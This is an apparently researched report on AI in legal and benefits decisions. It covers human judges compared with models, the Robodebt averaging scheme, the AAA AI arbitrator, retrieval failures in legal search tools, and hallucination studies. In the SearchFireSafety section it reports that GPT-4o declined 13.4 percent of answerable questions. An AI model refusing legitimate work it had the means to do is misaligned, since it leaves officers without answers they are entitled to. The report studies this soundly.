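The experiment had eight versions, and each judge had 50 minutes for one of them. Posner and Saran repeated it with newer models in *Silicon Formalism* (2026). *AI jako soudce*, an article in the Czech trade magazine Computertrends, reports the main results. The judges reached the legally correct answer 52 percent of the time, about the rate expected from choosing between two states at random. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro reached it every time. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92 percent, o4-mini 79, Llama 4 Maverick 75, and Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 both 50.

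The correct answer is open to argument under South Dakota's flexible standard, which gives a judge some room to choose differently. But the judges also made mistakes under Wyoming's fixed rule. The French trade article *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique* reports that they matched GPT-5's perfect score in only two of the eight versions, both set in Wyoming. In a summary of the original study, Spamann and Klerman (2023) add that judges who should have applied the flexible standard tended to follow the fixed rule instead. Some may have preferred the law of the place of the accident, but the experiment can't separate that preference from the effect of a fixed rule, because the fixed rule always pointed to that place.

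Posner and Saran argue that the judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because people can depart from a rule when following it would lead to a bad result. They do not conclude that the models are better judges. Posner asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" in a lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

The experiments only partially support this argument. In the war crimes case, the judges responded to the defendant's character, but that is hard to call wisdom because his character had no bearing on the appeal. In the accident case, sympathy made no detectable difference, so kindness to the more deserving party can't explain why the judges departed from the law so often. Some of the departures were probably simple errors that a judge's clerk might catch in ordinary work.

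For a benefits office, the answer to Posner's question may be yes, at least for part of the job. An officer has no power to shorten a six-year time limit for a likeable claimant or extend it for a rude one. The time limit in the overpayment case resembles Wyoming's rule, and an authority should want whoever applies it to behave like a careful law student. However, the researchers supplied the facts and the legal materials, so the perfect scores are weak evidence of whether a tool would find the transitional clause. The gap between 50 and 100 percent is also a reason to test the particular model an office intends to use.

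### What a person adds

A common argument for reserving decisions for people is that AI can't do the work. Paar (2026) argues that it lacks the social skills to find facts, the legal skills to assess them and the ability to give reasoned justifications. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested language models on the entry examination for Poland's appeal body for public procurement. The models did satisfactorily on the multiple-choice test, but none passed the written judgment. An authority would be unwise to base its choice on such results, because a rule that reserves decisions for people on the ground that software is incapable will lose its basis when the software improves. The best model in the 2026 German study by Zubaer and colleagues already wrote respectable legal opinions.

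The argument from mercy and unforeseen cases depends less on the current state of technology. *Artificial Intelligence in Courts and Dispute Resolution* gives the example of a machine that imposes the same sentence on a coerced, first-time juvenile offender and a habitual adult offender because the statutory elements of their crimes match. No legislature can foresee every such difference. Designers can make software take age, coercion and previous convictions into account, but this only helps with circumstances that someone thought of in advance, and a claimant may have a reason that fits none of the boxes on the form.

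Mercy also risks unequal treatment, because a claimant who writes a moving letter may do better than one who is equally poor but inarticulate. This suggests keeping a person where the law provides for leniency, such as a power to waive a debt for hardship, and requiring the officer to record the grounds. The hope that an officer will alter a date calculation for a deserving claimant is a poor reason to have an officer confirm it.

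Legitimacy is separate from accuracy. *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) argues that consistency can make a system more efficient while undermining substantive justice, and that acceptance varies across legal tasks and groups of people. A claimant may reasonably want someone to listen before the state takes money back. Still, Vos may be right that some people would prefer a quick answer from a machine to a long wait for a person. An authority could offer claimants an early conversation with an official to learn how many want one.

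Posner himself relies on accountability to argue for human decisions in close cases. If deciding one comes down to a coin toss, he said in the lecture, a person should do the tossing "so we can argue about it". He also points out that a model can give plausible reasons that aren't the reasons for its answer, but he says something similar about judges, whose published opinions don't always reveal what moved them. So the case for a human decider depends on others being able to question a named official, overrule them, retrain them or remove them from the job, rather than on people having perfect insight into their own motives. An institution can and should answer for its software too, but when no particular person decided a case, everyone involved can easily blame someone else.

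### One rule, many cases

A wrong rule in software can harm everyone it applies to, not just the people whose files reach one careless officer. Suppose 100,000 people face a decision. If officers make independent mistakes in 1 percent of cases, about 1,000 people get the wrong result. A single programmed rule with a 1 percent chance of being wrong for everyone has the same expected number of wrong results, but it harms either nobody or all 100,000 people.

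Supporters of automation can answer that a uniform error is easier to correct. Once someone finds it, the authority can fix the program and rerun every case, which nobody can do with the scattered mistakes of several hundred officers. This advantage depends on the authority being willing to look for the error and act on it.

Australia's government used the Robodebt scheme from 2015 to 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. Software took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported for each fortnight. If the person did not explain the difference, the averaged figure could become the basis of a debt. The calculation looked ideal for automation because it was simple and involved no discretion.

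The programmed rule had no basis in the statute, which tied entitlement to what people earned in each fortnight and did not let the government substitute an average for their actual earnings. Someone who earned 26,000 Australian dollars in the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the second half, would truthfully report no income for those last 13 fortnights. Averaging would assign them 1,000 dollars in every fortnight of the year, making those reports look false.

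In November 2019 the Federal Court declared, with the government's agreement, that a debt calculated in this way was invalid. When the court approved a class-action settlement in 2021, it said the government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.76 billion dollars from about 433,000 people. A royal commission (a public inquiry) reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned before the scheme began that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation.

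A human last step would not have prevented the unlawful debts if officers had only checked each debt against the instructions, because they would have found the arithmetic correct and signed. Robodebt did remove useful human work, since officials had previously asked employers for pay records and the scheme left claimants to find them. But officials had sometimes averaged income by hand before the scheme, which was also unlawful. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in individual cases that averaging could not establish a debt. The department did not appeal, and it kept the scheme running for more than two years afterwards.

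A person with real authority over one case may still have no power over the programmed rule that decided it. For rule-bound decisions made in large numbers, human review is most valuable before the first case. A named lawyer should compare each programmed rule with the statute then, and again after every amendment. That lawyer also needs the power to stop the program.

### A draft award and a human signature

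Many designers try to combine automation with human authority by having software draft the decision and a person approve it. The best-known apparent exception was the "robot judge" that Estonia was reportedly building for small claims in 2019. *Artificial Intelligence in Courts and Dispute Resolution* explains that the Estonian government later clarified that it had no such project.

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a not-for-profit organisation that runs private dispute resolution, launched an AI arbitrator on 3 November 2025, as it announced in *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The tool handles construction disputes between two parties who argue entirely on paper, and both must agree to use it. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, its current guide, sets out the process:

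1. The parties submit their arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The software summarises them, and the parties correct the summaries.
2. The software writes an overview of the case with a timeline, and the parties comment on it.
3. The software summarises the key issues for a human arbitrator to edit. It then analyses them, and the arbitrator gives it feedback.
4. The software drafts an award. The arbitrator revises it as needed and issues it.

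This is better than a screen with one "approve" button because the parties can catch a misunderstanding early, and the arbitrator can change the issues before the software builds an award on them. The arbitrator is also responsible for finding any errors in the draft, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*. The design does not settle whether people reliably find errors when a finished draft is in front of them.

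The parties never see the analysis of the issues or the draft award, so they can't tell what the arbitrator changed. Mondaq's *AI In Arbitration* describes *LaPaglia v. Valve*, in which a claimant alleged that an AAA arbitrator had "outsourced his adjudicative role" to AI. His evidence was only indirect, such as a 29-page award issued shortly after the final briefs and before a trip the arbitrator had planned. The court dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction and never considered the use of AI. A record of the draft and the arbitrator's changes would have been much better evidence for either side.

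The promised savings are also uncertain. The AAA estimates 20 to 25 percent less time and at least 35 percent lower costs. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports another AAA estimate, a fall from 60 to 75 days to 30 to 45 days, which is a cut of 40 to 50 percent if the ends of the ranges correspond. The AAA was already giving the first set of figures before the launch, and Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the tool had not yet produced an award by March 2026, partly because both parties have to opt in. The first set therefore came from testing rather than completed cases.

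A benefits office could copy the early correction of summaries and the human editing of issues, but it could not so easily copy the parties' consent. A construction firm that dislikes the AI arbitrator can insist on traditional arbitration, while a claimant who receives a repayment demand can't take the case to a different authority.

### A grid for choosing

Four properties of a decision help show where an official's time is most useful. A discretionary decision calls for a person because someone must choose among lawful outcomes and answer for the choice. Mistakes do more harm when a decision has severe effects or is hard to reverse. High volume increases the savings from automation, but also the damage one wrong rule can do, so it strengthens the case for having a person approve the rule more than for having one sign every file.

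The grid applies these properties to the overpayment case, assuming that the law allows each part to be automated.

| Part of the case | Discretion | Severity | Reversibility | Volume | Who should settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit and transitional clause | None | High: it can decide the whole case | Good if the authority keeps the dates and can rerun the rule | Every case | Software, using a rule that a lawyer has approved |
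| Who caused the overpayment | None, but conflicting evidence needs judgement | High | Fair while the records survive | Every case | An official if the facts are disputed or incomplete |
| What the claimant could have noticed | None, but it needs judgement | High | Fair: an appeal can correct it, but some claimants won't appeal | Cases of possible official error | An official before any finding against the claimant |
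| Waiver for hardship | Full | Very high for a poor household | Poor: a later refund may not undo an eviction | Cases where hardship is possible | An official |
| Sending the demand | None once the other parts are settled | High | Poor if deductions start at once | Every recoverable debt | Software, after an official has closed any open questions |

The third row allows a compromise. Software could apply the exemption when the evidence clearly favours the claimant, and pass every other case to an official. The authority would lose some money through mistaken exemptions, but no claimant would have to repay because a program had decided what they ought to have noticed. The authority could also write off small debts automatically, since a person's review may cost more than the debt is worth, and the claimant would then not face a demand that nobody has examined.

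Robodebt would have looked safe in this grid if its designers had filled it in on their own assumptions. They would have put "none" under discretion and probably "good" under reversibility, since a department can refund money. The discretion entry would have been accurate, but it would not have shown that the statute lacked the rule the system applied. An authority should therefore list the provision that authorises each automated step beside that step in the grid, and leave the step with an official if nobody can find one.

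## How a search tool returns the wrong law

A retrieval tool can quote a statute word for word and still give an officer the wrong law. Suppose the officer in the invented overpayment case asks the tool in May 2026 whether the authority can still recover an overpayment from May 2022. The search ranks the current section on time limits first because its wording is closest to the question. The model uses that section to draft an answer that the debt is out of time, because the authority had three years to recover it and four have passed. The section is real, and the quotation and arithmetic are correct, but the answer leaves out the transitional clause, which keeps the six-year limit for this debt.

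The clause is easy to miss. It might read, "The amendment in regulation 4 has no effect in relation to payments made before the commencement date." This wording doesn't mention recovery or time limits, and the clause may appear in the amending regulations rather than beside the section it affects.

Clauses like this change many outcomes in real law. For *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, Bae (2026) wrote a program to determine whether a Korean company counted as a small or medium enterprise on a given date, and compared its results with 10,901 yearly disclosures by listed companies. A 2014 transitional clause, which is not in the main text of the statute, let companies keep their status under the old rules until 31 March 2018. Adding the clause to the program raised agreement with the disclosures from 83–86 percent to 89–90 percent.

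An error of this kind can happen because the store lacks the clause, the search fails to find it, or the model receives it but doesn't use it. An office needs to know which part failed, because a better model can't reliably make up for a gap in the store. The table shows how seven common faults might look in the overpayment case.

| Fault | What the officer might read | Main repair |
|---|---|---|
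| Similar wording, different subject | A rule on recovering overpaid tax | Better search |
| Rule separated from its conditions | "Official error makes an overpayment exempt", with no mention of what the claimant could have known | Better store, with sensibly divided text |
| Cross-reference not followed | "Official error" in its everyday sense, because the definition is in another section | Better search |
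| Superseded or future version | The three-year limit | Store with every version, and a correct choice of date |
| Wrong jurisdiction or rank | A time limit from another region's regulations | Store with labels, and a search that uses them |
| Guidance in place of law | "The law requires a reply within 28 days", with a citation to a staff manual | Labels that reach the model and the officer |
| Incomplete or unofficial store | A confident answer with no sign of a gap | Better store |

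### Similar wording and legal relevance

A search tool that matches passages to a question by words or meaning works badly when people describe a problem in everyday language and the law uses technical terms.

Kim and Lee (2025), in *Where Does Legal AI Fail?*, measured how often searches miss the relevant law, using 1,039 questions that people had sent to South Korea's Ministry of Economy and Finance. They counted the provisions cited in the ministry's expert replies as the correct results. They searched 41,389 pieces of statutes and decrees by words, by meaning and by both together. For 52 to 56 percent of the questions, depending on the method, none of the cited provisions appeared in the first 200 results. Kim and Lee had excluded questions that named a law, so an official who knows the name of the relevant act would probably do better.

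Their tools also had a ranking step, in which another model compared the search results with the question and passed on the best 20. With the mixed search, this raised the share of cited provisions in the top 20 from about 17 to 29 percent. Ranking can move a provision up from ninetieth place, but it can't add one that the search missed. Better ranking went with fewer wrong answers in all six versions of the tool that used GPT-4o to write answers. With EXAONE-3.5, the other writing model, the benefit was clear in only two of six.

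Kim and Lee also report that, paradoxically, answers were worse when the search found more of the relevant provisions in its first 200 results. They suggest that the extra material overwhelms the model. The evidence is weak, since only four of their 36 estimates for this effect were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about two.

Their breakdown of causes needs similar caution. They had GPT-4o classify the reason for each wrong answer. It attributed about 72 percent of its own wrong answers to misinterpreting the law and about 27 percent to incorrect retrieval, which might persuade an office to spend on a better model. But the classifying model was given only the question and the two replies, not the search results, so it could not determine whether the writing model had received the right provision. Since so few of the right provisions reached the top 20, search faults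 probably caused more of the errors than the breakdown suggests.

### Rules without their conditions

When a database stores statutes in pieces, a piece may make little sense alone. De Martim (2026), in *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*, gives an example from Article 150 of Brazil's constitution. One sub-item refers to "religious entities and temples of any cult" and their charities, but the rule that governments may not tax them comes from the article's opening words and the item above.

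If the search returns only part of a law, the model has to supply the rest from its training. A missing exception is harder to notice than a missing rule, because the remaining text can still read as a complete, unqualified rule.

Dividing statutes at their own boundaries and attaching the governing words to each piece should prevent the simplest errors. Li, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Legal-DC*, indexed Chinese laws article by article as well as in ordinary passages. Their system outperformed existing ones by 1.3 to 5.6 percent on the main measures. But the model also checked its own work, so how much the article boundaries contributed is uncertain and may be small. Giving the model much longer pieces is not an easy alternative, because Li and colleagues found that irrelevant retrieved text could lead models to cite the wrong law. Changing how a statute is divided also doesn't help when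 the missing condition is in a different statute.

### Cross-references and SearchFireSafety

*Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) introduces SearchFireSafety, a test built around this problem. In South Korea's fire-safety law, an act sets out general principles, and three lower levels (a decree, a rule and technical standards) add the details. In one real case, someone asked the National Fire Agency how to measure the floor area of a storey with an open-air corridor. The answer helps determine whether the storey counts as "windowless", which can require equipment such as sprinklers. A search easily finds the definition of a windowless storey in the fire-safety decree, but that definition refers to a decree under the Building Act for the meaning of "floor area".

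The team divided 131 statutes and regulations, as they stood on 30 April 2025, into 4,467 pieces. They mapped the citations between the pieces using links on the government's legal website and a program that recognised references such as "the preceding Article". To test searches, they collected 876 questions that the public had sent to the agency and matched each citation in the agency's replies to the corresponding pieces.

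The improved search gives a provision extra points if passages near the top of the results cite it. The bonus is smaller when the citing passage refers to many others or when many provisions cite the same target. With one search model, this raised the share of relevant provisions found in the first ten results from 48.7 to 53.3 percent. With a stronger model, the share rose only from 53.8 to 54.7 percent. Training the stronger model on fire-safety questions raised the share to 57.3 percent, and adding the citation bonus raised it to 58.4 percent, which still left about two fifths of the relevant provisions out of the first ten results.

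A tool that lacks the linked provision should decline to answer, or at least say what is missing. To test whether models do this, Chae and colleagues had GPT-4o write multiple-choice questions from pairs of linked provisions. After removing some questions, including those answerable from the first provision alone, they had 3,395 left. They then withheld the second provision, told the models to use only the text supplied, and offered "cannot be determined" as an option.

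| Model | Correct with both provisions | Answered when it should have declined |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.2% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 86.1% | 45.6% |
| Exaone 3.5 7.8B | 81.7% | 47.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.5% | 48.7% |
| HyperClovaX-14B | 84.5% | 57.0% |

A model's accuracy when it had the complete law was a poor predictor of whether it would decline to answer when part of the law was missing. HyperClovaX was almost as accurate as GPT-4o when it had both provisions, but twice as likely to answer when it had only one. Further training on legal texts made the two Qwen models more accurate with complete law but less likely to decline without it, so a vendor's "legal" model may be worse at recognising when to decline than the general model it came from. The more cautious GPT-4o, however, declined 13.4 percent of the questions even when it had all the law it needed.

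All five models are well behind today's best, which may decline to answer more reliably. Some of the unsupported answers were probably right, because the models answered 56 to 67 percent of the questions correctly with no legal text. But an officer whose tool has found the exemption for official error and missed the definition can't tell whether the model recalled the answer correctly or guessed.

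### Old law and future law

A provision usually keeps its number when its content changes. Article 219 of the French tax code sets the standard rate of corporate tax, which fell in stages from 33⅓ percent in 2018 to 25 percent in 2022. A database that holds only the current text cannot return the 2018 rate, however good the search or the model.

Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026), in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, compared a store holding only the current text of French tax provisions with one holding 32,436 dated versions. They asked eleven models 209 questions about past law. On average, the models answered 2.7 percent correctly with the current text and 98.3 percent with the dated versions. The low figure was almost inevitable because the team had selected questions whose answers no longer appeared in the current text. The high figure is more informative, but the conditions were favourable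 because the questions specified the relevant date and 84 percent also gave the article number.

Searching the web is a weaker remedy. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tests language models on questions about German law that were written with a language model's help and checked by legal experts. In one, a police officer orders a blood test for a suspected drunk driver in March 2017, although a judge is available to authorise it. The order was unlawful then, but would have been lawful after an amendment that August. On questions of this type, Claude Opus 4.5 reached the right outcome 35 percent of the time from memory, 64 percent with web search and 81 percent with a store filtered by date. Across the models, web search did markedly better on questions about law from late 2014 onwards than on older law. But the web can also favour old versions of a law over new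 ones. In Korea, Chae and colleagues found that commercial search engines often rank fire codes from before a 2022 reform first, because those pages have collected more clicks.

The models themselves are biased toward newer law. China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021, but the old law still governs many disputes about earlier events. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the facts of cases that courts decided from 2022 to 2024, and scored them on naming the right provisions in the right version. All nine scored above 70 percent when the new code applied and below 25 percent when the old law did.

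When Huang and colleagues showed the models a single provision, the models identified the statute it came from at least 88 percent of the time, so failure to recognize the statutes does not explain the gap. Extra reasoning rarely helped much. A short reminder to consider when the events happened and whether the new law was retroactive helped more. It raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases from about 14 percent to about 50 percent, but Claude Opus 4.6's score rose only from about 2 percent to between 10 and 13 percent. An office could easily add such a reminder to its tool, but should not expect it to solve the problem.

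Even a search tool that has every version of a law needs to know which date to use when choosing between them. In the overpayment case, a tool that filters by the date of the decision returns a three-year limit. Filtering by the date of the overpayment returns the correct six-year limit, but only because the transitional clause also uses that date. If the clause had preserved the six-year limit only for debts that the authority had already demanded, the same filter could have returned the wrong limit. Huang and colleagues make this point about date filters in general. To be reliable, the tool has to find and apply the transitional clause.

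A search tool must also recognise when a transitional clause has expired. Bae points out that the current Korean decree still includes the 2014 clause at the end, years after that clause ceased to have effect.

A search tool can also return a law that has not yet taken effect. The French store contains versions that take effect as late as 2031, and a search could return one for a question about current law. Cymbler and colleagues list this as a separate fault but did not test it. *LexKairos* (2026), a set of tests on time in law, includes questions about whether a particular version was in force on a given date. These questions could catch both this error and the use of repealed law.

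### The wrong place, rank or kind of text

Neighbouring jurisdictions often have similar rules with different numbers. A search based on similarity alone can't reliably pick the right one, so the store has to label each text with its jurisdiction and the search has to use the label. There is less evidence on this fault than on outdated law. Huang and colleagues leave open whether models also favour some jurisdictions by default.

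A search tool may quote a regulation that conflicts with the statute above it, or it may quote a general duty from the statute and miss the number set in a technical standard below it. In both cases, the officer would see a genuine legal source. Labeling each source's legal rank helps with the first problem, but the second also requires the search to follow the links down to the detailed rule.

Guidance is a particular hazard because authorities write it in plain language, so it may well match an officer's question better than the legislation does. For example, a Korean ministry publishes interpretations of the rules on small and medium enterprises. Bae notes that the administration generally follows them but they do not bind the courts. Guidance should stay in the store because officials often have to follow it, but the tool should keep each passage's label attached when the passage goes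 into the draft.

Even the official, current text of a statute can mislead if courts have changed how it applies. Brazil's constitutional guarantee of the presumption of innocence has had the same wording since 1988. According to De Martim, the courts allowed imprisonment after a second-instance conviction in 1991, required a final judgment first in 2009, returned to the earlier rule in 2016, and required a final judgment again in 2019. A database of statutes alone, even with every version, would contain none of these four decisions.

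### Gaps in the store

Some law is never stored in a form that software can search. Chae and colleagues found that about 2 percent of their provisions had tables or formulas that the official website displayed as images, while detailed annexes came as PDF files. They used GPT-4o to transcribe this material and then corrected it by hand. An office that skips this work could miss the table that contains the rate or threshold it needs.

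The text may also come from an unofficial source. Prior and colleagues took their historical versions from buzer.de, a private website, because Germany has no authoritative, machine-readable public database of past statutes. Using a language model to reconstruct old versions from the amending acts is risky. According to Bae, an earlier study found that models merged a single amendment into a German statute exactly right only about half the time.

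A better model may detect that something seems missing, and a better search tool may report that it found nothing relevant, but neither can produce the official wording of a text that the store does not contain.

### Can a better similarity search fix this?

De Martim argues that better measures of similarity cannot guarantee legally adequate text, for three reasons. First, similarity between two passages is mutual, but legal dependence usually runs one way. For example, a sub-item needs the opening words of its article, but they do not need that particular sub-item. Second, successive versions of a provision share almost all their words, so a similarity score is not a sound basis for choosing between them. Third, a score cannot show which statute, amendment or ruling gives a passage its legal force.

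De Martim makes a convincing argument about guarantees, but does not establish how often similarity search fails in practice and reports no experiment comparing systems. The French results suggest that an office need not abandon similarity search altogether. In that work, a search by words and meaning found the article, then an exact lookup by date selected the version. Most of the benefit came from using each method for the task it suits.

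The design that de Martim proposes goes further:

- The store holds articles, paragraphs and items as separate legal units, each with a recorded place in the statute.
- Every amendment, repeal or binding ruling has its own entry, with links to the provisions it changed.
- Each version has two sets of dates, one for when it had legal effect and one for when it was in the official record.
- Software can use the store only through fixed operations, such as fetching a provision as of a date or listing every change to it.

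The language model translates the officer's question into these operations and writes up the results, but it does not work out which version was valid. In the overpayment case, fetching the time limit could also return the amendment of 1 April 2026 and its transitional clause, if someone had entered the link between them.

Entering such links is expensive. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026), a project to train search tools to account for dates, used paid law students to mark when provisions were in force across 13 amendment versions of three Chinese procedural and criminal laws. A benefits authority would need to do similar work for all its legislation and repeat it after each change. If someone enters a wrong date, the store will return the wrong version every time. When a later law contradicts an earlier one without expressly repealing it, the store should refer the conflict to a person.

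Even with a perfect store, the model might fetch the correct version of a law but never check whether a later ruling changed its meaning. De Martim suggests fixed sequences of operations to prevent this. The system would also have to decline questions outside its coverage. Declining is safer than a fluent guess, but a busy officer may then turn to an ordinary chatbot. De Martim's earlier prototypes combine all four features, but no widely documented system yet meets the full standard.

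Better retrieval does not always produce better results. When Bae had four language models write the Korean company rule as a program, no method of selecting the law for them was better across all four. Part of the rule is also in dispute, because readings differ on whether companies that were still too large after the transitional clause expired in 2018 received another three years of grace. The two readings lead to different results in 189 of the yearly disclosures. Of those, 130 match Bae's reading and 59 do not, although all the companies had the same text available.

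## How often the tools are wrong, and how to test one

Published error rates for legal AI range from about 1 percent to more than 80 percent. Much of this range comes from what the researchers counted as an error and which questions they asked, though the tools also differ in quality. An office choosing a tool should check how each study defined an error before looking at its error rate, and expect to run its own test.

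### The commercial tools of 2024

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) reports the first preregistered test of commercial legal research tools. The team registered their questions before they saw any results. They put 202 questions about US law to three retrieval tools: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. They also asked GPT-4, which had no legal database to search. Eighty questions were general legal research, 70 depended on the jurisdiction or on changes in the law, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise.

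The team called an answer hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. An answer was incomplete if the tool refused to respond or gave no source for its main points. Only answers that were both correct and properly sourced counted as accurate.

By these definitions, the three retrieval tools hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of the questions, less often than GPT-4. Lexis+ AI answered 65 percent of the questions accurately, and Westlaw's tool 42 percent. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated far less often than Westlaw's tool, but more than 60 percent of its answers were incomplete. At least 17 percent of all its answers were hallucinated, so more than two fifths of the complete ones were wrong or misgrounded. A low hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret without the refusal rate.

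Vendors defined hallucination more narrowly. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and its links did lead to real documents. But when the team asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI described a real case that another judge had decided.

The study's definition is lenient in one respect, since an answer to only part of the question counted as correct if it contained nothing false. If an officer asked whether the claimant in the invented case had to repay, a reply that gave the right time limit but left out the power to waive the debt could count as correct.

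### Counting claims and counting answers

Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, analysed the answers of eight retrieval systems. Each system combined one of four language models with either BM25, which searches by words, or E5, which searches by meaning. Experts had validated the reference answers to the 317 questions, of which 149 were in English about the GDPR and 168 were in French about Luxembourg's civil code.

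The study divides each answer into claims, the smallest statements that someone could verify separately. A claim counts as hallucinated if the evidence contradicts it or does not support it. The *claim-level error rate* is the share of claims that are hallucinated, and the *answer-level error rate* is the share of answers with at least one such claim.

| Search and model | GDPR: claims per answer | GDPR: claim-level rate | GDPR: answer-level rate | Civil code: claims per answer | Civil code: claim-level rate | Civil code: answer-level rate |
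|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6 | 4.6% | 29.5% | 6.1 | 17.9% | 45.8% |
| BM25, Mixtral 8x7B | 10.1 | 3.4% | 20.1% | 6.4 | 16.4% | 41.1% |
| BM25, GPT-4 | 13.5 | 2.9% | 30.9% | 6.9 | 4.1% | 15.5% |
| BM25, GPT-5 | 17.9 | 1.5% | 20.1% | 7.5 | 1.2% | 8.3% |
| E5, Llama 3.1 8B | 9.2 | 9.5% | 48.3% | 5.7 | 11.2% | 32.1% |
| E5, Mixtral 8x7B | 6.0 | 4.7% | 21.5% | 4.0 | 4.7% | 13.7% |
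| E5, GPT-4 | 6.9 | 3.0% | 20.1% | 4.3 | 3.3% | 9.5% |
| E5, GPT-5 | 9.5 | 5.6% | 36.2% | 6.2 | 4.9% | 22.0% |

GPT-5 with BM25 had the lowest claim-level error rate on both sets of questions, yet one in five of its GDPR answers contained an error. Small error rates add up over a long answer. If each claim independently has the same chance *p* of being wrong, an answer with *n* claims contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 17.9 claims and a 1.5 percent error rate, that probability is 1 − 0.985^17.9, or about 24 percent.

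The observed rate was 20.1 percent, or 30 of 149 answers. It was lower than the formula predicts partly because errors clustered. The 30 faulty answers contained 51 hallucinated claims in total, and half of these answers had more than one. If each hallucinated claim had been in a different answer, 34 percent of the answers would have been faulty.

GPT-4 with E5 got twice as large a share of its claims wrong on the GDPR, but its answer-level error rate was the same because its answers were shorter, averaging 6.9 claims. A vendor that quotes only a claim-level error rate can therefore make a long-winded tool look safer than a brief one. To keep the answer-level error rate below 5 percent with 17.9 claims per answer, a tool would have to get fewer than one claim in about 350 wrong, assuming errors are independent. But an office shouldn't simply prefer short answers, since a tool can also keep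 them short by leaving out conditions and exceptions.

Neither rate measures how much an error matters. Most faulty answers had a single hallucinated claim, which could be a harmless aside or the time limit that decides the case.

Das and colleagues also report strict rates, which should count only claims that the evidence contradicts. An unsupported claim may still be true, though an officer can't rely on it without finding a source. For GPT-5 with E5 on the GDPR, the ordinary answer-level rate is 36.2 percent and the strict rate is 5.3 percent, which suggests that most of its errors were unsupported additions. But a strict rate should never exceed the ordinary one, and for GPT-5 with BM25 on the civil code, the strict rate is 16.6 percent and the ordinary rate is 8.3 percent. The two rates can't have come from the same set of labels, so the split between unsupported and contradicted claims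 is unreliable.

### False premises and different kinds of question

Some questions are based on a rule that does not exist, and a good answer corrects the mistake. For example, one question in the Luxembourg study is how the GDPR requires organisations to submit their assessments to a public registry, which it does not require.

The benchmark had only 13 false-premise questions, and GPT-5 with BM25 answered them without hallucinations. A legal expert from outside the team then wrote 142 new questions, half on the GDPR and half on the civil code. On the new false-premise questions, the same system's answer-level error rate was 30.8 percent for the GDPR and 32.3 percent for the civil code.

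The system's overall error rate on the civil code also rose, from 8.3 percent on the benchmark to 33.8 percent on the expert's questions. That was level with one of the Llama systems and well above both GPT-4 systems, which were below 10 percent. Llama systems still did badly, and Das and colleagues conclude that the main patterns carried over to the new questions. But an office that had chosen the benchmark's best system for work on the civil code would have chosen poorly for the expert's questions.

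The benchmark also sorts its questions into types that legal experts, officials or citizens might ask, though these aren't records of real users. On the civil code, Llama with BM25 gave faulty answers to 26 percent of the expert questions, 72 percent of the officials' and 80 percent of the citizens'. Das and colleagues suggest that experts' precise wording may leave less room for unsupported inferences. GPT-5 with BM25 showed the opposite pattern, with error rates of 11.7, 3.5 and 2.9 percent, perhaps because experts also ask harder questions. An office can't tell from these results which pattern its own tool will follow, so it should test the tool with questions worded as its staff would type them.

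### Newer models

GPT-5, the newest model in the Luxembourg study, is well behind today's best, so a current system of the same design may make fewer errors, but newer models have not always been more reliable. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave the same 92 legal drafting prompts to eight successive ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 case citations. They counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or its name did not match the reference. About 25 percent of citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23 percent with the best GPT-4o release of 2024, then rose to 6.57 percent with GPT-5.1.

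These rates are minimums, because a real case that did not support the point still counted as a good citation. The newer models also cited more cases per document, so whoever checks the draft has more to do. An office that has tested a tool therefore can't assume the vendor's next model will do as well.

### Comparisons with lawyers

A tool's error rate is easier to judge when compared with that of people doing the same work. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared four AI products with lawyers on 200 legal research questions about US law. The lawyers could use any resource except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. The products scored 74 to 78 percent and the lawyers 69 percent.

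These scores combine accuracy (50 percent), sources (40 percent) and presentation (10 percent), so they don't show the share of answers that were correct. Graders also gave partial marks, so an answer that reached the right conclusion despite minor legal errors could still earn two of the three points for accuracy.

This scoring favoured long answers. When asked whether the Federal Trade Commission has power over nonprofit organisations, the lawyers gave a short reply that lacked the exceptions and scored 18 percent, while the products scored 80 to 100 percent. But the lawyers had fewer scores of zero overall. A benefits office that cares mainly about avoiding wholly wrong answers might prefer the lawyers' results, despite their lower average.

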